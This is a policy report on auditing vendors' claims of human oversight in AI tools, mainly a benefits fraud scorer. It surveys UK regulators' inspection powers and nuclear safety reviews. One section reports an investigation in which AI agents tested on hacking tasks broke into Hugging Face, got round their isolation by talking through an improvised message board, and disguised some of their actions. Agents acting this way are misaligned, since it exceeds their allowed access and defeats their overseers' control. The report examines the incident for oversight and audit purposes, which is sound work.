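A fraud tool is far simpler than the systems the levels were designed for, so auditing it should cost less. The levels still help to describe how far a finding can be trusted. An auditor at Level 1 might accept a letter from the vendor stating that no timer exists. At Level 2, the auditor would check the code and logs for a sample of customers, but could miss a setting that only one customer outside the sample had switched on.

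### Evidence for the five parts of the claim

Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that a small change in settings can make an audit out of date. Few researchers have worked on audits of whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that looked at how a system's parts work together or fit their surroundings. Only four assessed oversight, which the paper defines as whether it is clear who has authority to decide and whether those people use it. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying one, and only a quarter described a direct role for vendors. In one audit of AI development, at the drug company AstraZeneca, dependence on outside suppliers limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

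Public auditors have some methods to build on. The Netherlands Court of Audit has had a framework since 2021 that covers both simple rules and machine learning, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, wrote a white paper and audit catalogue with counterparts in four other countries, which it describes in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*. There is less guidance on auditing how people and AI systems work together. Vadlamani and colleagues find no good benchmarks for this and say it is unclear where to start.

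As a starting point for the benefits example, the table below matches each part of the vendor's claim to the evidence that would come closest to settling it.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Who holds it | What a lighter check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to action bypasses the caseworker | Workflow code, this customer's settings, and a list of every account with permission to stop a payment | Vendor, and the office for its payment system | A timer, or automatic suspension above a very high score |
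| The screen shows what the caseworker needs in order to disagree | A live test account with the same settings as a caseworker's, loaded with invented claims | Vendor and office | Details that appear in the sales demonstration but not in the live product |
| The caseworker has time and authority | Time-stamped logs of each file opened and each decision, caseload records, and private interviews | Mostly the office | Targets that reward quick acceptance |
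| A rejection takes effect | A trial in which the auditor rejects test flags, uses the stop function and follows the cases for at least a week | Vendor and office | A flag that returns overnight, or a letter already in the queue |
| Caseworkers do catch errors | Planted errors at the office, plus specialists' fresh decisions on a sample of accepted flags | Office | Missed errors behind a respectable override rate |

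An auditor could start with the list of account permissions. Software acts through accounts, as staff do, and the fraud tool may have its own account on the office's payment system. If no automated account can change a payment's status to "stopped", that rules out most of the possible ways to bypass human oversight. Black-box queries could not give the same assurance, however many the auditor ran. If the tool's account can make that change, the auditor would need to read the code and settings to find out when it does so.

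The auditor also has to confirm that the code they inspected is the code in use. Software engineers can do this by comparing the two versions' hashes, or digital fingerprints. The auditor has to check settings separately for each customer, because two offices can run identical code with different timers. The auditor would also have to specify which later changes void the findings.

Logs can show that a payment stopped before a caseworker made a decision, but only if they accurately record who acted and when. If the software writes "confirmed" without naming the account responsible, an entry from the timer looks the same as one from a caseworker. The clocks in the payment system and the fraud tool may also differ, and an error of a few minutes could make it look as if the caseworker decided before the payment stopped.

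The trial of the stop function should cover work already in progress. When a manager pauses the tool, it may stop raising new flags while flags already in the queue from the day before still stop payments the next morning. The auditor can use invented claimants for this trial, as long as the office first makes sure that no real payment depends on the result.

The auditor would rarely need the model's weights. The main exception is checking the explanation on the caseworker's screen. If the screen lists a shared bank account as a reason for the score, the auditor should check whether the shared account raised it. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods of explaining a model's decisions are often misleading, and that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match their reasoning. For a simple scoring model, the auditor could learn a lot by submitting the same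 claim with and without the shared account. Most of the other evidence is ordinary software, settings and office records.

### Trade secrets, personal data and security

Vendors have real reasons to resist access. A competitor could learn from their code, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have copied features of a model or extracted its training data with only black-box access. Auditors who work for rival vendors might carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

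The usual way to protect confidential material during an audit is to have the auditor inspect it on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. A software auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and read code in a secure room at the vendor's office, on a monitored computer without an internet connection. The vendor could also let the auditor test the model remotely without being able to copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues describe trials involving the AI company Anthropic and AISI in which secure hardware protected each side's secrets from the other, but the trials so far have used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

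When an auditor works on the vendor's premises, the vendor may be able to see which files the auditor opens and which tests the auditor runs. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent this, so that companies cannot use what they see to prepare for the next audit. They also propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

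Personal data is a harder problem for the benefits office than for the vendor. Case files may contain bank details, medical letters and details of people's relationships. The auditor can use invented claimants for many tests and replace names with codes in the logs. But specialists who re-decide a sample of cases need to read the real files, because removing every sensitive detail could remove the reason a flag was wrong. They could read them at the benefits office so that no files leave the building.

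Security is the best argument against publishing everything. A fraudster who knew the tool's exact thresholds could stay just below them. Lin and colleagues accept that vendors have partly legitimate reasons to keep system prompts private, and suggest that independent auditors review the prompts in confidence while the public sees only whether a product has passed. But a claimant would learn very little from that result alone. For the fraud tool, it would be better to give the full report to the public body that ordered the audit and publish a version without the thresholds. The auditor, rather than the vendor, should make the final decision on what to remove.

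### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but limited the dates they could look at, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions.

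The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. However, the terms of their investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The report therefore cannot establish whether OpenAI's staff could have noticed the agents and stopped them, which an audit of human oversight would need to determine.

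The researchers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had chosen itself, and supplied another 1,196, some of them duplicates, only for their third visit. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but METR says that both extra visits substantially deepened its understanding and led to significant revisions.

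The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised as something else. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes. An auditor of the fraud tool would have much smaller logs to read, but should still ask whether the tool can alter them.

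OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR assured readers that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also admits that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they are wrong, but an auditor that depends on AI companies for future invitations has a reason to be lenient.

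On similar terms, an auditor of the fraud tool could truthfully report that caseworkers had reviewed every flag in the records the vendor supplied. But if the vendor had chosen records from a fortnight when the timer was switched off, the brochure's claim would still be false.

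## Which legal powers reach a vendor's system

METR's researchers saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. A regulator with statutory powers doesn't need the vendor's consent, but each statute limits whom the regulator can inspect and what it can demand. Those limits matter for the fraud tool because the vendor and the benefits office each hold part of the evidence. The regulator also needs a legal requirement to audit against. Several UK regulators can demand a lot of evidence about an AI system but have no rule that makes poor human oversight a breach in itself.

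### The ICO's audit powers

The ICO enforces data protection law, which covers almost any AI system that helps to decide something about a person. It can audit controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The benefits office is a controller. The vendor may be a processor, a controller or neither, depending on how it supplies the tool.

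On 30 September 2026 the regulator's functions passed from a single Commissioner to the Information Commission, which has a chair, a chief executive and other members. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) describes this as a change of governance that leaves the regulator's role unchanged. The regulator was still publishing under the name ICO in October.

The ICO can compel an audit with an assessment notice under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. The notice can require a controller or processor to let ICO staff onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, give them copies and explain the material. ICO staff can also watch any processing of personal data that takes place there. At the benefits office, they could sit beside a caseworker as real flags came in, open the tool's settings page and ask the office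 to explain a ten-day timer.

The power has limits. Section 146 lets ICO staff inspect, examine and observe, but it does not mention tests, so it is unclear whether they could insist on running invented claims through the tool. They can interview people who process personal data for the controller, but only if those people are willing. An appeal normally suspends the notice. If the ICO explains why the matter is urgent, it can require compliance after seven days, or sooner if it also has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but even a few days' warning leaves time to change a setting before the inspection.

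Since 5 February 2026, the ICO has also been able to use an assessment notice to require the organisation to commission a report from an "approved person". Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025), a legal blog post, compares this with the skilled person reports that financial regulators can demand. The ICO chooses the subject and can specify the report's contents. The government's factsheet gives the workings of an encryption system as an example of a suitable subject. Nothing in section 146 appears to prevent the ICO from ordering a report that uses a planted-error test to measure how many wrong flags caseworkers catch, as long as the result helps show whether the office complies with data protection law.

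The organisation under audit nominates the expert and pays for the work. The ICO can reject its choice, and can appoint someone itself if the organisation is unable to. These powers reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

Compulsory interviews began on the same day. Under section 100 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO can order a person to attend and answer questions if it suspects that a controller or processor has broken the law. The person must be the controller or processor, have worked for it, or have helped to manage or control it. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is an offence. The phrase "otherwise working for" might cover a vendor's engineer who maintained the tool at the benefits office. It is unlikely to cover a developer who wrote the timer at the vendor's own office and never dealt with the customer, unless the vendor was itself a controller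 or processor under suspicion.

The ICO would probably need a warrant to operate and test a system itself against the owner's wishes. Under Schedule 15 to the 2018 Act, a judge can authorise its staff to search premises and to operate and test equipment used for processing personal data. The judge can do so if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offence, and to believe that evidence is on the premises or viewable from there. A judge can also grant a warrant when a controller or processor has failed to comply with an assessment notice, even if nobody suspects a breach. A benefits office that refused to cooperate with a routine audit could therefore face a search of the premises named in the notice.

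### The test of meaningful human involvement

An assessment notice lets the ICO check compliance with data protection law, including what that law requires of the caseworker. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since February 2026, replaced the rules on automated decisions. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The rules apply if the decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, as stopping a benefit payment would.

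The Act doesn't generally require organisations to involve a person in decisions. If a significant decision is solely automated, the controller must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These particular safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved. The previous law banned solely automated significant decisions unless they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Most such decisions are now lawful if the safeguards are in place.

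A false oversight claim can therefore put the deployer in breach but not the vendor. Suppose the benefits office believes the brochure, concludes that a caseworker decides every case, and doesn't set up the safeguards. If the vendor's timer has been confirming flags that nobody opened, the office has been making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. The duty to provide them falls on the office as controller, so the vendor may have broken none of these rules.

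The rules are stricter for "special category" data, which includes health data. They still ban solely automated significant decisions using this data unless the person has given explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the fraud tool relies on medical letters, adding an appeals form after discovering the timer might not be enough to make the office's decisions lawful.

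The Act gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far a decision results from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria. The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take the relevant data into account.

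A reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. It also says that designing or building the system doesn't count as such involvement, since this happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. A vendor therefore couldn't defend the timer by saying that a human chose its length.

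The draft is also relevant to the hold "pending review", where the money stops before a caseworker opens the file. The ICO says a human must be involved before the organisation applies a decision to someone, and that an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud is potentially a significant decision. A benefits hold looks similar. If the ICO applied the same reasoning, the brochure's promise of review "before any payment stops" would be false, and the later review would not make up for the lack of human involvement when the payment stopped.

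These criteria correspond fairly well to the first four parts of the vendor's claim, which concern bypasses, information on the screen, the reviewer's time and authority, and whether a rejection takes effect. None of the criteria sets a minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch. Trained caseworkers who read every file and have full authority but miss 80% of wrong flags might still meet them. An auditor could argue that such reviewers don't understand the system's limitations, but the ICO's draft gives no miss rate that would establish this.

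Arguably, the flag itself is also a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. UK courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Under this definition, the rules might cover some scores before a caseworker sees them. The definition would place duties on the vendor only if the vendor were a controller for the scoring, as SCHUFA was.

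The test is different for the police and the intelligence services. The police test uses the same phrase, "meaningful human involvement", but counts only adverse effects as significant. Police forces can also omit the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore arguably not count as entirely automated if staff had a "reject" button but never used it.

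Ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. Without a new Act, they could require evidence that reviewers catch errors, or declare that a weak form of review is good enough.

### Guidance and a statutory code still in preparation

The ICO's five criteria do not yet have the force of a statutory code. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in the year. The ICO's introduction to the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), addresses data protection officers, compliance staff and technical leads at organisations that carry out automated decision-making, including those that buy or use tools from external vendors.

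Regulations recorded in UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026) require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making. The duty took effect on 12 May 2026. The regulations impose no new duties on businesses, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). Before the ICO can issue the code, a panel of experts must consider a draft and Parliament must approve it. Courts will then have to take the code into account where relevant.

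The code had not appeared by early November, when *UK Report November 2026* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. The ICO was still collecting evidence for it until 20 November, through a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call's six themes include accountability and automated decisions, and that its questions cover logging and who counts as the controller. The answers on logging and controllers could matter more to an auditor than another definition of "meaningful", because good logs would help show whether a person or a timer confirmed a flag, and the controller is the organisation that must answer for the result.

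### A vendor that is neither controller nor processor

Whether the ICO can send the fraud tool's vendor an assessment notice depends on how the vendor supplies the software. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers and scores claimants' records for the benefits office, it is a processor, so the ICO can send it a notice and inspect its premises. If it also uses those records to train its next model for its own purposes, it is probably a controller for that training. But if the office installs the software on its own computers and the vendor never handles claimants' data, the vendor is normally neither a processor nor a controller, and in that case the ICO cannot send it an assessment notice.

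The boundary can be hard to draw in practice. The ICO explains in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that companies in the supply chain have different levels of control and that models reach users in many ways. A support engineer who can log in to the office's live system may handle personal data even if the vendor sells the product as software only. A vendor that trained the tool on real people's records before selling it could be a controller for the training, but it wouldn't obviously be responsible for a workflow timer that another organisation later switched on.

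The ICO can still demand information from a software-only vendor when it reasonably needs that information to investigate a suspected breach by a controller or processor. Section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets it send an information notice to "any person" for this purpose. The 2025 Act made clear that such a notice can require documents. Magrath's table of commencement dates, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, dates this change to 20 August 2025. If the ICO suspected that the benefits office was taking unlawful automated decisions, it could therefore order the vendor to produce the design documents for the timer, and probably the relevant source code.

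However, the ICO needs a suspicion before it can use that route, and the first sign of a hidden bypass may be in the code it wants to see. The notice also doesn't let ICO staff enter the vendor's office, watch a demonstration or order an expert report about the vendor's product. They could search the vendor's premises with a warrant if a judge accepted that evidence of the benefits office's breach was there. Even then, they could test only equipment used, or meant to be used, for processing personal data.

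Auditing the benefits office would provide a good part of the evidence anyway. ICO staff could see its settings, caseworkers' screens and logs, and could inspect the program itself if it is installed on computers that the office runs. They might not be able to read the program, because vendors usually deliver software in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily follow. The office can give the ICO only what it has, which depends partly on its contract with the vendor. Data protection law requires processors to let controllers audit them, but it gives a buyer no such right against a vendor that never processes the buyer's data.

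The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires controllers to build data protection into their processing by design. It only encourages software producers to do so, in a non-binding introductory recital. A vendor can therefore make the design choice that defeats human oversight while its customer carries the legal duty. This is an example of the shift of liability to deployers that the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised.

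### Ofcom's power to watch a system in operation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a much clearer power to see software running. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users share content, search engines and providers of pornography. A benefits tool is well outside its remit. A closer case would be a vendor that sells a social network an AI moderation tool and promises that a trained moderator checks each post before the tool removes it.

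Under section 100 of the Act, Ofcom can require the social network to generate information as well as hand over existing records. It can also view remotely, in real time, how the network's systems, features and algorithms work and the results of any test or demonstration it orders. Ofcom could therefore choose a set of posts and watch what happens to each one, including whether any disappears before reaching a moderator, without relying on a policy document.

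The live viewing power applies to online services and certain businesses connected with them, but section 100 also lets Ofcom demand information from other people who appear to have it, which could include a moderation vendor. Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint a skilled person to write a report, or require the social network to appoint one, at the network's expense. Companies that supply relevant services to the network must give the skilled person reasonable help, so the vendor may have to explain its code even though Ofcom's main target is the network.

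Ofcom can also enter premises, and Schedule 12 lets it serve an audit notice requiring a service to open its premises, equipment and records to inspection. These powers match several of the access needs in the fraud tool's evidence table. An Ofcom audit could compare the workflow in the vendor's brochure with the one running on the network's servers.

Ofcom can't enforce the vendor's promise directly, because the Online Safety Act doesn't require a moderator to approve each automated removal. The Act does require services to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children, to run complaints procedures and to consider users' freedom of expression. Ofcom's codes of practice also cover the training and resources of moderation teams. If the vendor's promise turned out to be false, Ofcom would have to connect it to some other failure, such as a poor risk assessment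 or a complaints process that didn't work.

### Tests by large technology firms and misleading claims

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has two sets of powers. One applies to the few technology companies with "strategic market status" under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can designate a company only after an investigation of a particular digital activity, and only if its group's turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. In October 2025 it designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation did not include Google's Gemini assistant at that point.

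Section 69 of the 2024 Act lets the CMA require a designated firm to carry out a specified test or demonstration, or to vary its usual conduct so that the CMA can see the effect. If Google claimed that a person could review a certain kind of automated removal from its search results, the CMA could order it to process test cases while officials watched. This is perhaps the most direct testing power the six regulators have, but it exists to enforce competition rules in the firm's designated activity. The CMA can also require a report by a skilled person. It can set conduct requirements for fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Human oversight is not one of these purposes. The vendor of a specialist fraud tool is also unlikely ever to meet the turnover threshold for designation.

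The CMA's other powers cover misleading claims by companies of any size. The 2024 Act prohibits traders from misleading consumers, including by presenting true statements in a deceptive way. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken this prohibition and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These rules could apply to an app that sells consumers "human-checked" AI advice if nobody checks it.

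The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit advertising aimed at businesses if it deceives or is likely to deceive the traders it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour. The CMA and local trading standards services enforce the regulations. They can demand information and, with some restrictions, enter business premises and inspect products. They can also ask a court to stop the advertising. The court can require the advertiser to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the advertiser does not provide adequate evidence.

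The rules on misleading marketing to businesses are the closest UK law comes to testing a vendor's claims directly. They judge the vendor against its own claim, whereas other regulators have to find a separate duty that the system might breach. They apply whether or not the vendor processes personal data. A brochure that promised review by trained caseworkers might be misleading if the product encouraged them to accept 300 flags in five minutes, although a court would have to decide what a business reader would take "review" to mean.

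The 2008 regulations may not cover the benefits example, however. They protect people acting for purposes related to a trade, business or profession, and it is not obvious that a government office buying fraud software counts. The CMA would have a stronger case if the vendor sent the same brochure to banks. A buyer can also sue the vendor for misrepresentation or breach of contract, but must collect the evidence and pay for the case. The buyer would also be more likely to sue after something has gone wrong than before relying on the tool.

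### Skilled person reviews and critical suppliers in finance

Banks use AI tools much like the benefits office's to flag suspicious payments. The banks' supervisors are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets either regulator require a report by a skilled person on almost anything relevant to its work. The regulator can appoint the skilled person or approve the firm's choice, and the firm usually pays.

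Section 166 also requires anyone who provides, or has provided, services to the firm on the matter under review to give the skilled person any help that person reasonably needs, and a court can order them to comply. If a bank bought the fraud tool and the FCA ordered a review of how staff handle the tool's flags, the vendor would have to cooperate even though it is not a regulated firm. This reaches further than the ICO's report power when a vendor only supplies software, because section 146 puts the duties on the controller or processor.

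Financial rules on outsourcing provide another route to a vendor's system. When a financial firm outsources an important function, its contract must give the firm, its auditors and the regulators access to relevant data and the supplier's premises. These rules might cover a fraud tool that a vendor runs as a service for a bank. If the bank buys a licence and runs the software itself, that may not count as outsourcing.

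One financial rule imposes human oversight at the design level. Firms that trade by algorithm must monitor the trading in real time and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once (a "kill switch"). A regulator can test the kill switch by timing the cancellation. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for compliance and must have enough knowledge and documentation about the software to meet its obligations. For most other AI tools in finance, firms have only broad duties on systems and controls, the responsibilities of senior managers and the treatment of customers. The FCA could use these duties to criticise a bank whose staff approve every flag, but it would have to explain why the review was inadequate, because no rule sets a detection rate.

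Since 2023 the Treasury has also been able to designate critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Once a supplier is designated, the regulators can make rules for it directly, demand information from it and order skilled person reports. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Treasury had not designated any companies, a year after the regulators' detailed rules took effect. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

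Designation would close the gap for some very large suppliers, but probably not for the seller of a fraud tool used by four banks. The rules concern resilience, including how a supplier maps its dependencies, tests its response to disruption and handles incidents. A supplier could satisfy them even if its customers' staff accepted nearly every wrong output, as long as the service kept running.

### Duties on designers and suppliers of work equipment

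The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, is unusual among the six because its main statute puts duties directly on designers. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. They must also arrange the necessary testing and give users adequate information. A company on trial for breaching the duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

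Suppose a maker claims that any worker can stop its warehouse robot. Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspectors can enter the warehouse or the maker's factory, examine documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions. If an article appears likely to cause danger, section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets them have it dismantled or tested. They could check the stop button against the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which require makers to fit controls that bring a machine safely to a complete stop and, with some exceptions, emergency stop devices. Separate regulations require employers to provide stop controls on work equipment where appropriate.

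The stop button is easier to regulate than the caseworker's judgement because an inspector can test it directly. But the machinery rules deal more with whether a worker can stop the robot than with whether the worker will notice that it needs stopping. Section 6 also lets a designer or supplier shift part of its duty to the buyer by obtaining a written undertaking that the buyer will take specified safety measures, such as keeping a trained supervisor beside the robot.

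The Act defines an article for use at work as plant or its components, and plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software inside a robot fits this definition much better than a fraud-screening program on an office computer. A wrong benefits decision is also not normally a workplace safety risk. HSE might take an interest if an AI tool set caseworkers' targets so high that the pressure damaged their health, but it would be protecting the caseworkers rather than the claimants.

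### The equality regulator's evidence powers

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can seek evidence from almost anyone, but it can't inspect a system. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can hold an inquiry into a broad subject, investigate an organisation that it suspects of breaking equality law, or assess whether a public body has met the public sector equality duty. During any of these, Schedule 2 lets it order any person, including a software-only vendor, to provide information, produce documents or give oral evidence. The Schedule gives it no power to enter the vendor's premises, run tests or commission an expert at the vendor's expense.

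The EHRC can open an inquiry without suspecting that anyone has broken the law, so an inquiry would suit a survey of AI fraud tools across government. An inquiry report cannot say that an identifiable organisation has broken the law. The EHRC would need a formal investigation to reach that conclusion about one vendor or deployer.

Equality law contains no general duty of human oversight, but a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling limits how far a public body can rely on an oversight claim. In *Bridges*, a man challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force said officers checked each match before acting on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard, but noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. It held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by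 race or sex.

The software's supplier had refused to share details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty. If the benefits office has no evidence on bias, pointing to its caseworkers may not be enough, so it has a strong reason to demand access in the contract. The vendor does not owe the public sector equality duty merely because it sells to a public body. It could still be liable for knowingly helping a customer to discriminate, but that would be difficult to prove if the vendor had never checked for bias.

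### Powers compared

The following table shows what the law allows each regulator to do. It does not show whether the regulator has used these powers on an AI system or has the staff to do so.

| Regulator | Whom the powers bind | What the regulator can compel | Duty on human oversight | Reach over a software-only vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Controllers and processors; anyone, for information about a suspected breach | Documents, entry, explanations, viewing of live processing, expert reports and interviews; tests of equipment with a warrant | No general duty; meaningful human involvement decides which rules apply | Information once it suspects a customer's breach, or a search with a warrant |
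| Ofcom | Online services covered by the Online Safety Act; others for information | Documents, live viewing, tests, skilled person reports, entry and audits | No duty for a person to approve each automated output | Information, and help for a skilled person |
| CMA, digital markets | Mainly firms with strategic market status | Documents, tests, demonstrations and skilled person reports | None | Mostly requests for information |
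| CMA, misleading claims | Traders that make the claims | Information, inspection of products and entry with restrictions; a court can require proof of a claim | None, but the vendor's own claim becomes the standard | Direct, if the claim reaches consumers or traders |
| FCA and PRA | Regulated financial firms and designated critical suppliers | Documents, investigations and skilled person reports | Live monitoring and a kill switch for algorithmic trading; broad duties elsewhere | Help for a skilled person reviewing a customer |
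| HSE | Employers, and designers, makers, importers and suppliers of work equipment | Documents, entry, answers and tests of dangerous articles | Stop controls on machinery | Direct for software in work equipment; doubtful for office software |
| EHRC | Anyone with relevant evidence, during a formal inquiry, investigation or assessment | Information, documents and oral evidence | None, but human review does not replace checks for bias by public bodies | Evidence only, with no entry or tests |

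## Safety regimes that examine the operator's role before approval

None of the regulators compared above has to approve an AI system before a vendor sells it. In nuclear power, transport and medicine, officials or their delegates examine some products before use, and they can also examine what the designer expects a human operator to do. Reactor designers have relied on operators as a safeguard for decades, so the nuclear regulator has the most developed way of testing claims about the operator's role.

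### Nuclear reactors

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine new reactor designs through generic design assessment, which can start before anyone has chosen a site. The company under assessment "will normally be the vendor", according to ONR guidance from 2019, so ONR deals directly with the designer.

The process is voluntary for vendors. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* explains that the regulators consider only designs the government has asked them to assess. World Nuclear News's *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that the energy department directed them in September 2026 to start on the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor. The vendor pays the regulators' costs. Whoever wants to build the reactor will still need a site licence from ONR, so skipping the assessment only delays scrutiny of the design.

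The vendor submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which ONR examines in that order and in increasing detail. A "human based safety claim" is a statement that a person will do something the plant's safety depends on, such as closing a valve soon after a pipe breaks. In ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Human Factors* (2018), which covers a Hitachi-GE reactor, the inspector could trace each of these claims to one of the plant's basic safety functions. The vendor claimed that operators would not need to intervene in the first 30 minutes after a fault, because automatic systems would control the reaction and cool the fuel.

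ONR's human factors inspectors, who specialise in how people perform with equipment, then examine a sample of the claims. They expect the vendor to break each task into steps, list what the operator could get wrong, and compare the time the task takes with the time available. On the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design that ONR assessed between 2017 and 2022, this analysis showed that an operator could not reach certain valves and power them up in time after a loss of coolant. ONR (2022) reports that the vendor solved the problem by changing the design so that the operator could do this remotely. In another accident scenario, a leak inside a steam generator, the estimated time was also too long, even without allowing for the crew isolating the wrong generator first. The vendor suggested that its assumptions were too cautious. ONR did not think the problem insurmountable, but found it unclear how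 the vendor would deal with it.

The vendor also had to show what would happen if operators failed. It recalculated the plant's risk assuming that they would fail at each claimed action one time in a hundred, and the design still met ONR's numerical objectives. Beck's participants missed errors far more often, although reactor crews do a very different job. A benefits office could similarly calculate how many claimants would wrongly lose money if caseworkers missed a fifth, or four-fifths, of the fraud tool's wrong flags.

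### ONR's challenge to Automatic Diagnosis

The UK HPR1000 design included a tool called Automatic Diagnosis. After a plant fault, it suggests to the control room crew what has gone wrong and directs their response. General Nuclear System (GNS), which handled the assessment for the designers, tried to keep the tool out of the safety case by arguing that the tool had no safety function and so needed no safety justification. According to ONR's *Justification For The Use Of Automatic Diagnosis* (2020), this argument relied largely on a safety engineer noticing the tool's mistakes and protecting the plant from them, which is a claim about human oversight.

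ONR had already asked twice for a risk assessment without receiving an adequate one. It objected that the tool told operators what to do after a fault, so a wrong diagnosis could lead them to do something dangerous. It also expected a very high dependence between the tool's errors and the crew's, because a crew that receives a wrong diagnosis is likely to act on it.

That dependence can make a safeguard much weaker than it looks. Suppose the tool misdiagnoses one fault in 100, and an engineer working alone misdiagnoses one in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure once in 1,000 faults. But if the engineer accepts half of the tool's wrong suggestions, the combined failure happens once in 200. A planted-error test would measure the rate that matters, which is how often the engineer goes wrong after seeing the tool's wrong answer.

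ONR sent GNS a list of what it had to show. Most of the items would work as questions about the fraud tool.

| What ONR asked GNS to show | Equivalent question for the fraud tool |
|---|---|
| How the tool can fail, and what the operator would then do | What kinds of wrong flag does it raise, and do caseworkers stop the payment? |
| How known human problems with such aids add to the consequences | How strong is automation bias at this office's caseload? |
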